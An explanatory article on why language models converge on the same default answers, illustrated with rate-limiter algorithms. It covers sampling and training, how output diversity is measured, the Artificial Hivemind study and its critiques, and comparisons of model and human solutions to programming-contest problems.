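# Why language models converge on a default answer, and whether training or instructions cause it

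## What does it mean for a language model to have a default answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many requests have several good answers. There are countless metaphors for time, for example, and more than one sound way to design most software components. Yet a model tends to give the same answer each time, and different models often give that answer too. A model's default answer is the valid answer it gives most often when the prompt (the text it receives) leaves the choice open. Convergence, which many papers call homogenisation, means that answers cluster around one or a few of the valid options.

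A rate limiter makes a convenient example, because its options are few and well known. It is the part of a web service that caps how many requests a user may send in a given time, for instance to stop someone guessing passwords at a login page. Engineers have five standard ways to build one:

- A token bucket refills with tokens at a steady rate, each request uses up one token, and the service rejects any request that finds the bucket empty.
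- In a leaky bucket, each request raises a counter that drains at the permitted rate, and the service turns requests away while the counter is full.
- A fixed window counts the requests in each clock minute (or other period) and starts again from zero when the next one begins.
- A sliding-window log stores the time of every request and counts those that fall within the last minute.
- A sliding-window counter estimates that same figure from two numbers, the current minute's count and a share of the previous minute's.

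None of these is best in every situation. *Rate Limiting Patterns*, a guide to building them on the Redis database, describes the trade-offs. A fixed window takes few resources, but under a limit of 100 requests a minute, a user can get 200 through in two seconds by sending 100 just before the minute turns and 100 just after. The log prevents this, but its memory use grows with traffic. A token bucket handles short bursts well but is harder to implement correctly.

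Working engineers choose differently as a result. *Scaling your API with rate limiters* (ptarjan, 2017), example code for a post by the payments company Stripe, uses a token bucket as its request limiter. The web server NGINX comes with a leaky bucket. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for other companies' websites, chose a sliding-window counter. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, explains that the leaky bucket had two settings that were hard to tune, and that Cloudflare's shared storage could not update it in one indivisible step. The counter is approximate, but it misjudged 0.003% of requests in a check of 400 million.

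When asked to design a rate limiter, language models usually build a token bucket, one of five algorithms in everyday use. In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) had teams of five AI agents design a rate limiter in 20 trials, and reports that they built "the standard token bucket" without considering sliding or fixed windows. All the agents were copies of one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Vigraham scored which trade-offs they discussed, not how often they chose each algorithm. The observation is still a clear case of a default, because the agents settled on the same common algorithm without being prompted to use it.

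### How a prompt becomes an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words (no relation to the tokens in the bucket). Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A token with score zᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is what "sampling" means, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole step on the longer text.

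As an invented example, suppose a model has written "I'll use a" and that, at a temperature of 1, the next word is "token" with probability 60%, "sliding" with 20%, "fixed" with 12% and "leaky" with 8%. The probability of "token" rises to 86% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 42% at 2. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely option, even if its lead is slim. Many developers also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and drops the rest. If that total is 90% and the temperature is 1, the first three words here reach 92%, so "leaky" is never chosen.

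Raising the temperature is therefore an obvious way to get more variety, but it also makes unlikely tokens more probable everywhere in the answer, including places where only one token makes sense. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Hivemind* that higher temperatures tend to produce incoherent text.

A language model chooses each token based on the text so far, including what it has already written, so an early choice affects later ones. Once the model has written "token", "bucket" is almost certain to follow, and then code with a capacity and a refill rate. One name for this is *forking paths*. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a story in which Billy wakes up in either a hotel or a spaceship, and the rest of the story differs depending on that word.

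The point where possible answers diverge need not look like a decision. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example in which a small Meta model was solving a word problem about a birthday. After "There are 4 friends", its most likely next token was a comma, and the solution that followed left out the birthday host. The word "invited" was already among its top three candidates. When the researchers reduced the influence of generally frequent words, "invited" became the most likely next token and the solution was correct. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows how a slight preference for a common token can determine a whole answer.

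A model with a slight preference for one answer can still give others. At a temperature of 1, the imaginary model above would open with something other than "token" in four runs out of ten. A model gives the same answer nearly every time only if its preference is strong or the sampling settings exaggerate a weak one.

### Where the probabilities come from

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention both the governor of Florida and John McCain, along with a string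 of loosely connected dates. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still predicts tokens, but now it trains on example requests paired with good answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning then pushes it towards the answers that people prefer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its scores guide the first model's training. Lambert points out that SFT adjusts the model token by token, whereas RLHF works on whole responses and also teaches the model what to avoid.

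The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems or code that passes its tests. Not every model goes through every stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work.

Any of these stages could favour the token bucket. Web pages might describe it most often, or raters might recognise and like it. A test suite that accepts any working rate limiter doesn't reward a model for varying its answers. Whichever stages contribute, the trained model's "prior" is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers before the prompt favours any of them.

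The prompt usually consists of a system prompt and the user's request. The system prompt is text that an application's developer places before the conversation, such as a statement that the model is a coding assistant at a firm that uses Python. The request is what the user types. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, with markers to show which is which. Users often cannot see the system prompt, so an answer that seems unprompted to them may result from the developer's instructions.

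### Telling the kinds of convergence apart

Repetition within one model differs from agreement across models, although people often confuse the two. If one model always built a token bucket and another always built a leaky bucket, each would repeat itself but they would never agree, so a user could get a different design by switching models. If both always built a token bucket, the user would get the same design from either one.

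Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and reported both effects. In one case, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models often give only a small, canonical part of a large set of valid answers. The size of these effects is disputed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of the similarity would be expected between any answers to the same prompt, though some of it remains under their stricter comparison.

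Convergence also differs by cause. It is prior-driven if it appears even when the prompt favours no answer, and instruction-driven if it appears only when the prompt prescribes or favours one. Vigraham, who compares the two in an experiment on design agents, calls them natural and induced. Removing the instruction shows which kind it is, because only prior-driven convergence remains.

Suppose the prompt "Design a rate limiter. Use a token bucket." produces a token bucket in 19 of 20 runs. To find out why, we can delete the second sentence and run the prompt another 20 times. If the count is still 19, the instruction had no effect and the convergence is prior-driven. If the answers spread over all five algorithms, the convergence was instruction-driven. If the count is 14, both the prior and the instruction contributed.

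It matters which answer the runs agree on, as well as how many agree. If the instruction had named the leaky bucket, deleting that instruction might leave just as many runs in agreement, but on the token bucket. A score that measures only variety would then stay the same, even though the agreement had first come from the instruction and now came from the prior.

A prompt's wording can favour an answer without requiring it. In the mildest version of Vigraham's prompt for another task, a job scheduler, the only such wording was a remark that "most implementations" use a certain design. The test can show that a default comes from the trained model, but not which stage of training produced it. Vigraham attributes the token bucket default to that design's dominance in the training data, but did not examine the data.

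No prompt is fully neutral. Even after an instruction is deleted, the wording of the request, its language, the format it asks for and anything else in the prompt can shift the probabilities. When Vigraham added an unrelated technical document to the rate-limiter prompt, the share of known trade-offs that the teams discussed rose from about 3% to 39%. Prompts therefore leave a choice open to different degrees, and a default that appears under several open wordings is better evidence of a prior than one that appears under only one.

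### Why it matters, and when it does not

People worry about convergence mainly because so many of them now ask the same few models. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety across users. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). The effect was stronger in tasks that constrained the ideas people could offer, as a design brief does. On factual knowledge, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) ran 200 prompt templates on each of 155 topics through 27 models and sorted some 70 million claims by meaning. The claims in ordinary Google results were at least 18.7% more diverse than those of GPT-5,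 the most varied model in the study. The University of Copenhagen's announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied, but the scores (2,621 for GPT-5 and 3,110 for Google) make it about 16% less. Diversity has risen over the past three years in most of the model families in the study, although larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

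Sometimes, though, the user wants a stable answer. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types by what would count as a meaningful difference between two answers. When a question has one correct answer, no difference is meaningful and variety is error. A maths problem can be solved by different methods but should end in the same result. For some types, including design problems, the paper counts a different solution strategy as a meaningful difference.

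A default can be useful even in design. Someone who needs a working rate limiter by the afternoon will probably be happy with a token bucket, and a company that asks for limiters in ten services would rather maintain one design than five. Cloudflare's engineers, however, had to rule out the leaky bucket, and a token bucket needs the same sort of multi-step update. A model that offered them only its default would have left out the design they ended up using.

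## How is convergence measured, and what can the measures get wrong?

Suppose a model designs a rate limiter in 20 separate runs of the same open prompt, and 17 designs use a token bucket, two use a sliding-window log and one uses a fixed window. The model clearly has a default, but quantifying it is harder because the usual measures capture different properties of the designs, and some can indicate variety where a user would find none.

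### Counting the answers

The simplest measures start from pᵢ, the share of runs that gave answer i. Here the shares are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The last column of the table shows the values these measures would have if the model had used each of the five standard algorithms four times.

| Measure | Formula | The 20 designs | An even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal share | largest pᵢ | 85% | 20% |
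| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ | 0.75 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Effective number of answers | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 1.36 | 5 |
| Coverage | options seen / options on the list | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Modal share is the easiest measure to understand, but it doesn't reflect how the other answers are distributed. It would still be 85% if the other three runs had produced three different algorithms.

Entropy takes those runs into account. An answer's surprisal, −log₂ pᵢ, is high for rare answers, and entropy is the average surprisal over all the runs. Entropy is zero when every run gives the same answer. In the example, almost three-quarters of the 0.75 bits comes from the three runs that did not use a token bucket, so a few unusual answers can change entropy a lot.

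The effective number of answers, 1/Σ pᵢ², is easier to interpret. The sum Σ pᵢ² is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the pool match (putting the first one back before drawing again), which here is 0.7225 + 0.0100 + 0.0025 = 0.735. The effective number is therefore 1/0.735 = 1.36, meaning the designs match as often as they would if the model chose between 1.36 equally common answers. Some researchers use the same name for the exponential of the entropy, which gives rare answers more weight and comes to 1.68 for these designs. Both formulas are reasonable, but their results can't be compared with each other.

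Measuring coverage requires a list of the options in advance. An option counts as covered if a single run picks it, so the one run that chose a fixed window adds as much to coverage as the 17 that chose a token bucket.

The results also depend on whether researchers count the options a team discusses or the ones it builds. If a team of AI agents compares all five algorithms in every run but always builds a token bucket, its discussions cover all five options while its designs cover only one, with a modal share of 100% and an entropy of zero. Designs can also vary across teams when each team considers only one algorithm, if different teams consider different ones. An increase in Vigraham's trade-off scores therefore does not by itself show that the designs became more varied.

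### What counts as a different answer

Measuring convergence first requires deciding which answers count as the same. Token bucket implementations in Python and Go are one option to a user choosing an algorithm, but might be two to a user learning Go.

The taxonomy by Jain and colleagues ties this decision to the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Example | What makes two answers different |
|---|---|---|
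| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | A different correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | A different outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors 196 has | A different method |
| Problem or design with partly checkable solutions | A comfortable room that uses little energy | A different strategy |
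| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | A different factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Different creative elements, such as plot or genre |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | A different view |

A rate limiter fits the design row, so it makes sense to count algorithms and ignore the programming language.

Jain and colleagues tested the taxonomy with 22 people, who judged whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Half of the participants used a general definition of "different" and half used the taxonomy's. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement), so the taxonomy seems close to what people already mean by "different". The researchers left out maths problems because the participants lacked the training to judge them.

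Automatic measures did less well unless they also used the taxonomy. A measure based on shared vocabulary had a correlation of 0.63 with the verdicts of the people who had only the general definition, and one based on embeddings, which the next part explains, had 0.78. Language models that applied the taxonomy's definitions reached 0.90 to 0.94. The gap was wider on design tasks, where the correlations were 0.46 for vocabulary, 0.66 for embeddings and at least 0.83 for the language models, but this result comes from only 15 pairs.

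Schaeffer and colleagues call it circular to have a language model rate the similarity of language-model text, because such judges prefer writing that resembles their own. This is less of a problem when a model sorts rate limiters by algorithm than when it rates metaphors, since a person can check the algorithm labels against the code.

### Measuring similarity without a list

Most open-ended requests have no agreed list of answers. Researchers therefore often use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts on related subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. For n answers with vectors z₁ to zₙ, the mean pairwise similarity is

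S = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j.

To measure repetition within a model, researchers compare its answers in pairs (190 pairs for twenty answers) and average the results. To measure agreement across models, they compare each answer from one model with each answer from another.

These averages are easy to misread. Suppose any two designs with the same algorithm have a similarity of 1, and any two with different algorithms have 0.7, because both are still about rate limiting. The 20 designs in the example then average 0.92. An even spread over all five algorithms, the most varied result possible, would still average 0.75, which could be mistaken for strong agreement.

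The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number. It puts them into an n × n table K with ones on the diagonal, finds the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n (numbers that describe how many independent directions the answers spread over, and that add up to 1), and computes

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The Vendi score is 1 if all the answers are identical and n, the number of answers, if none has anything in common with another. If different algorithms have a similarity of zero, the 20 designs score 1.68, the same as the exponential of their entropy. At a similarity of 0.7, they score 1.35, and the perfectly even spread scores only 2.4. The Vendi score doesn't require sorting answers into categories, but it can be no more accurate than the similarities used to compute it.

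### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, uses mean pairwise similarity as its main measure of convergence. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

The researchers began with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 requests with many possible good answers. They ran their main tests on 100 of these, including requests for a metaphor about time, a tip for managing coworkers and a 30-word essay on global warming. Three people rated each of the 100, and the majority judged 89 of them open-ended.

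Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p setting of 0.9. The paper gives detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with the highest score for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max, which come from different companies.

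Jiang and colleagues also tested whether changing the wording or the sampling settings would make answers less similar. When they paraphrased 30 of the requests, answers to different wordings had an average similarity of 0.781, compared with 0.821 for answers to the same wording. They also raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p sampling, which adjusts the cutoff for unlikely tokens based on the model's confidence. They report that 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

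Another test pooled all 25 models' answers to each request and picked out the 50 most alike. These came from about eight models on average, so the closest matches were often between answers from different models.

The paper's opening example is a two-dimensional plot of 1,250 metaphors about time. The researchers described the metaphors as forming "just two primary clusters", a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

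### Are there really two clusters?

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 more recent models and 12 topics, then checked the description in several ways. In the new data, the two plotted dimensions held only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, so groups that are far apart in the full space could overlap in the plot. Three clustering methods applied to the fuller embeddings found between 4 and 52 groups per topic. That range is so wide that the number of clusters is a poor guide to the number of ideas.

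A more direct check is to read the metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, record what each of 750 new responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some responses offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. In the 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of their own models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

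So the two-cluster description is wrong. The models have one dominant metaphor and some rare ones, which makes them look no more original than two clusters would.

In these data, the effective number also depends heavily on the formula and on which responses researchers include. Schaeffer and colleagues use the exponential of the entropy, which gives 6.23 for all the metaphors. The other formula, 1 / Σ pᵢ², gives about 3.6 when applied to the published counts for all the metaphors. Leaving out the responses that list several options lowers the entropy-based number to 1.86. A response that lists several metaphors gives the user a choice, but it doesn't show that the model would pick different ones if asked for a single metaphor.

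Time was also a favourable example for the Hivemind claim, because it had the most repetition within each model out of the 12 topics the researchers fixed in advance. Across all 12, the most common idea made up 48% of the responses that the labelling model could classify, which is still a strong default but far below the river's share of responses about time.

### Similar compared with what?

The more serious objection is that the null, meaning the similarity to expect if there were no convergence, is too low. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated that comparison and found a median similarity of about 0.11 for unrelated pairs. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a topic, a language and probably a length.

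They proposed a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief who steals hours. To find these pairs, they grouped the answers to 50 requests by their embeddings, and separately had a language model label the ideas in the answers to 15 requests. The pairs found with embeddings had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% of them were above 0.8. The pairs found with labels had a median of 0.70, and 20% were above 0.8. A similarity above 0.8 therefore does not show that two answers contain the same idea.

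Some of the effect remains, since the 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues reported above 0.8 is about two to three times the share among different-idea pairs. This ratio is rough because the 61.2% may be a share of averages rather than of individual pairs. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a share of response pairs, but elsewhere in the same analysis they first average the pairs for each request. Averages vary less than individual pairs do, so if the 61.2% is a share of averages, the two figures are not strictly comparable.

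The finding about eight models also lacks a null baseline. The 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if each model's answers formed a separate group, and from about 22 of the 25 models if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is between the two, but nobody has worked out what number to expect from models that are genuinely different.

Jiang and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism in their original paper, warning that the river-and-weaver picture may oversimplify creative expression and that embedding similarity may not capture the full variety of the responses. They also left open whether the repetition comes from training data, later training or something else. The two teams disagree more about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues called for changes to training, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt was enough to raise their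 measures of variety.

### Alike in meaning, different in form

Another limitation of embeddings is that they combine many kinds of similarity into one number. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated these kinds with 25 measures of content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style.

They first asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and 0.14 with those for form, which was not statistically significant. In one example, two answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated their overall similarity 2 out of 5. Matching the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation for meaning to 0.61. Jain and colleagues had found a much higher correlation for embeddings, 0.78 compared with 0.42 here. The pairs in Jain and colleagues' study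 covered everything from dice rolls to advice, which probably made the differences easier to detect.

Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts. For each measure they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model (D_intra), from different models (D_inter), and from random prompts and models (D_random), and combined the three:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra).

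N is 1 if answers from different models are as close together as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings, the distance was 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs, so N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91. N was 0.34 for BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and only 0.12 and 0.10 for the phrases that open and close an answer. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words.

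That conclusion fits the river metaphors, but N exaggerates the contrast. The random pairs mostly come from different prompts, which is the weak null that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, so even when they come from different models, their embeddings are much closer together than those of random pairs, and this pushes N towards 1. The answers look less uniform in the raw distances, where those from different models were still about 1.7 times as far apart as those from the same model. Qiu and colleagues use N to rank the measures and report the raw distances beside it.

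Their comparison over time, which does not depend on N, covers 15 models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. Among the measures that changed significantly, 17 of 22 showed answers from the same model becoming more alike, and 14 of 21 showed answers from different models becoming less alike. Embeddings alone would have missed some of the divergence between models, because the embedding distance fell by 10% while the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. The models were mostly small and their sizes varied from year to year, so the results describe these releases but do not explain the trend.

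For design questions, a measure can miss convergence or overstate it. Two models might present a token bucket so differently that a measure of form treats the designs as distinct. On the other hand, a token bucket and a leaky bucket may have very similar embeddings, because their explanations share most of their vocabulary. Labelling each answer by its algorithm avoids both errors.

### Are people any more varied?

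Even a strict null doesn't show how varied people's own answers are, which is the comparison that matters most for worries about human creativity. "Time is a river" is an ancient human metaphor, and people would also mostly complete "as busy as a" the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for a small pilot, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

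In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared 50 answers from each of 23 models with volunteers' answers to the same 390 prompts, in 13 languages. The volunteers had written theirs for OpenAssistant, an open project to collect chatbot training data. The average similarity was 0.857 for answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.657 for answers from different people.

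The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because one model answering 50 times is more like one person answering 50 times than like 50 people. The gap is 0.093 in that comparison, less than half the 0.200 gap for a single model. Models agreed with each other more than people did in all 13 languages except Basque. Davey and colleagues also defend the single-model comparison, arguing that people hear from many other people but often consult the same model.

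The researchers checked the result for a single model with two other embedding models and with a measure that uses no embeddings. That measure is the fraction of all the four-character sequences in two texts that appear in both. It averaged 0.275 between answers from the same model and 0.133 between answers from different people. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap.

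The study does not show how much of the gap comes from ideas and how much from style. Answers from different people had an average similarity of 0.657, lower than the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for model answers with different ideas. The prompts and languages differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that models share a way of writing that makes their answers more similar even when the ideas differ. Researchers could separate the effects of ideas and style by labeling the ideas in both sets of answers and comparing how often the most common idea appears in each.

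### How many runs are enough?

Twenty runs are enough to reveal a strong default but not to measure it precisely. With token buckets in 17 of 20 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 64% to 95%. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many runs.

Rare answers are even harder to measure. If a model chooses a fixed window 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will not include one. Coverage of three out of five algorithms might therefore mean that the model never uses the other two, or just that it rarely does. Coverage tends to rise with more runs, so comparing two models makes sense only over the same number of runs.

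Chance also produces some apparent convergence. If a model chose among the five algorithms uniformly at random, the most common one would appear a little over six times in 20 runs on average. The modal share expected by chance in this experiment is therefore about 32%, not 20%.

Davey and colleagues had 50 answers per prompt from each model but only about three from people. Some common measures divide the number of distinct phrases in a pool by the total number of phrases. That ratio falls as the pool grows, so the models would have looked more repetitive because they had written more. Averaging similarity over pairs of answers avoids this bias. But the 1,225 pairs from 50 answers are not independent evidence, because they all come from one prompt. Davey and colleagues therefore treated each prompt as a single observation in their statistical tests.

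### Variety among answers that work

Incoherent output can also produce a high diversity score. Davey and colleagues found that two of the smallest models in their study, versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, seemed unusually varied in languages such as Japanese and Basque. The researchers then read the output and found that much of it was incoherent. Random strings of characters have little in common, so they lower the average similarity.

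The same can happen with fluent answers. Jain and colleagues used general instructions to get different responses to questions with a single correct answer, and five attempts produced about two distinct answers on average. At least one of the two had to be wrong.

Researchers who work on code often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If c of n samples pass the tests, the usual estimate is

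pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. Comparing pass@1 with pass@10 shows whether repeated attempts help. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. One that solves every problem in half of its attempts also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%.

Pass@k does not measure variety among the correct answers. If all 17 token buckets in the original example pass their tests and the other three designs fail, pass@1 is 85% and pass@2 is 98%. A second attempt therefore helps considerably, but every working design uses the same algorithm. The effective number of answers is 1.36 for all 20 designs but exactly 1 for those that work, and only the second figure describes the user's real choice.

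## How narrow are the answers to familiar coding and design problems?

Much of the evidence on how many algorithms a model uses comes from programming contests. Sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder publish problems with tests and many people's solutions, so researchers can compare a model's correct programs with human programs that passed the same tests.

### Fewer algorithms than people use

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) made an early comparison of this kind in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*. They use "generative monoculture" to mean that a model's answers vary less than the human-written answers in its training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so the researchers used public solutions that the models had probably been trained on. They chose 100 easy Codeforces problems and 20 correct human solutions to each, then sampled GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet until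 each model had at least 20 correct solutions to every problem.

GPT-3.5 then picked out the algorithms in each program from a fixed list. The researchers scored each pair of programs by the Jaccard index, the number of algorithms the two share divided by the number that appear in either. If one program uses sorting and binary search and the other uses only sorting, the index is 1/2. On most problems, the models' solutions had a high average index and covered a narrower range of algorithms than the human solutions. The models' code was also repetitive. A plagiarism detector gave their solutions very high scores and the human solutions a score of zero on every problem.

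The models' programs were also more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human submission, and the correct ones ran faster and used less memory. Some of the variety in human programs may therefore consist of slow methods that few users would miss.

In *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of algorithms directly. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, compare correct solutions and group those that used the same logic. They calculated the effective number of algorithms as the exponential of the entropy. On the easiest AtCoder problems, this number was 2.08 for people, 1.55 for a 33-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek Coder and 1.22 for GPT-4o. On the easiest Codeforces problems, the figures were 2.31, 1.72 and 1.38.

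Human solutions also vary little. Lee and colleagues read the human solutions to introductory problems and found that most used the same algorithm. The models have stronger defaults on these problems than people do.

GPT-4o solved the most AtCoder introductory problems and used the fewest algorithms, but models that solve more problems don't always use fewer algorithms. On the easiest Codeforces problems, the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved more than the 6.7-billion-parameter one and also used a wider range of algorithms. Instruction tuning also had mixed effects. It reduced the smaller DeepSeek model's effective number from 1.65 to 1.54 on the AtCoder introductory problems, but raised it from 1.38 to 1.46 on the Codeforces ones.

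These counts depend on a judge that makes mistakes. Human reviewers accepted 91% of its decisions about programs with similar text, but only 72% when the text was very different, and in those cases the reviewers often disagreed with each other. In one error, the judge treated a program that cubes a number as having the same logic as one that lists every combination and counts them. The text of human programs varies more than that of model programs, so errors like this could affect the human and model counts differently.

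### Which algorithms the models leave out

A count of algorithms does not show which ones are missing. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) addressed this by collecting 7,623 contest problems, each with two human solutions, A and B, that differ as much as possible. They found the pairs by narrowing down the correct C++ solutions with two automatic similarity measures, then having language models judge the most promising candidates.

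Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, labelled every solution at three levels, with labels for 13 paradigms (general strategies), 64 techniques and 22 data structures. For one Codeforces problem, solution A is "greedy" (it makes the best-looking choice at each step) and keeps running totals. Solution B uses dynamic programming, which stores the answers to smaller problems in a table and builds on them.

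Jangra and Muresan first asked 24 models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 test problems, without requesting variety. They measured the variety of the correct solutions with the Vendi score. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score of any model, 4.84, compared with 14.27 for people. When they compared equal numbers of human and model solutions to each problem, the model reached 31% of the human score.

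Lee and colleagues found only two or three algorithms for a typical contest problem, so the figure of 14 is not a count of the algorithms people know. The similarities come from an embedding model that Jangra and Muresan trained to recognise algorithms, but it also reacts to other differences in the code. In a small test, it gave pairs of programs with the same behaviour but different text an average similarity of 0.87 instead of 1. People's coding styles vary a lot, so the 31% probably exaggerates the gap in algorithms.

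Combining the solutions of all 24 models raised the score only to 6.69, less than half the human figure. This is a fairer comparison than one model against many people, and it suggests the models have similar defaults. Those defaults also tend to be the approaches most popular with people. The more often people chose one approach over another, the more often the models did too, with an average correlation of 0.695.

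### Asking for a different algorithm

Jangra and Muresan's coverage test uses the labels instead of embeddings. It includes only 484 test problems, those where A and B share no label at the level that separates them. The two solutions differ in paradigm on 274 problems, in technique on 104 and only in data structure on 106. A model covers a problem if at least one of its ten solutions matches A and at least one matches B.

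The researchers tried four kinds of request with three models:

- Independent requests ask for a solution each time, with no mention of earlier ones.
- "Five at once" asks for a set of five solutions in a single response.
- Iterative requests show the model its earlier solutions and ask for a fundamentally different approach.
- Steered requests name the paradigm, technique and data structures of A or B.

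The table gives the percentage of problems covered. The last column applies the same test to other people's solutions, as a realistic ceiling.

| Model | A and B differ in | Independent | Five at once | Iterative | Steered | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Paradigm | 28 | 50 | 61 | 47 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Technique | 22 | 32 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Data structure | 10 | 18 | 23 | 16 | 80 |
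| Gemma 4 E4B | Paradigm | 34 | 31 | 44 | 48 | 71 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Technique | 16 | 14 | 33 | 37 | 57 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Data structure | 6 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 78 |
| Phi-4 | Paradigm | 25 | 30 | 25 | 27 | 68 |
| Phi-4 | Technique | 12 | 15 | 8 | 27 | 55 |
| Phi-4 | Data structure | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 77 |

With independent requests, the three models had similar coverage of paradigms. With iterative requests, Gemma 4 31B more than doubled its coverage and came close to the human ceiling, but Phi-4 did not improve. Phi-4 solves far fewer of these problems, so it has few correct alternatives to offer. The comparison is rough because each model was scored on a different subset of the problems.

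All three models did badly on data structures, where the best result was 23%, compared with a human ceiling close to 80%. Some choices of data structure, such as whether to store numbers in a list or a grid, probably matter less to users than the overall strategy.

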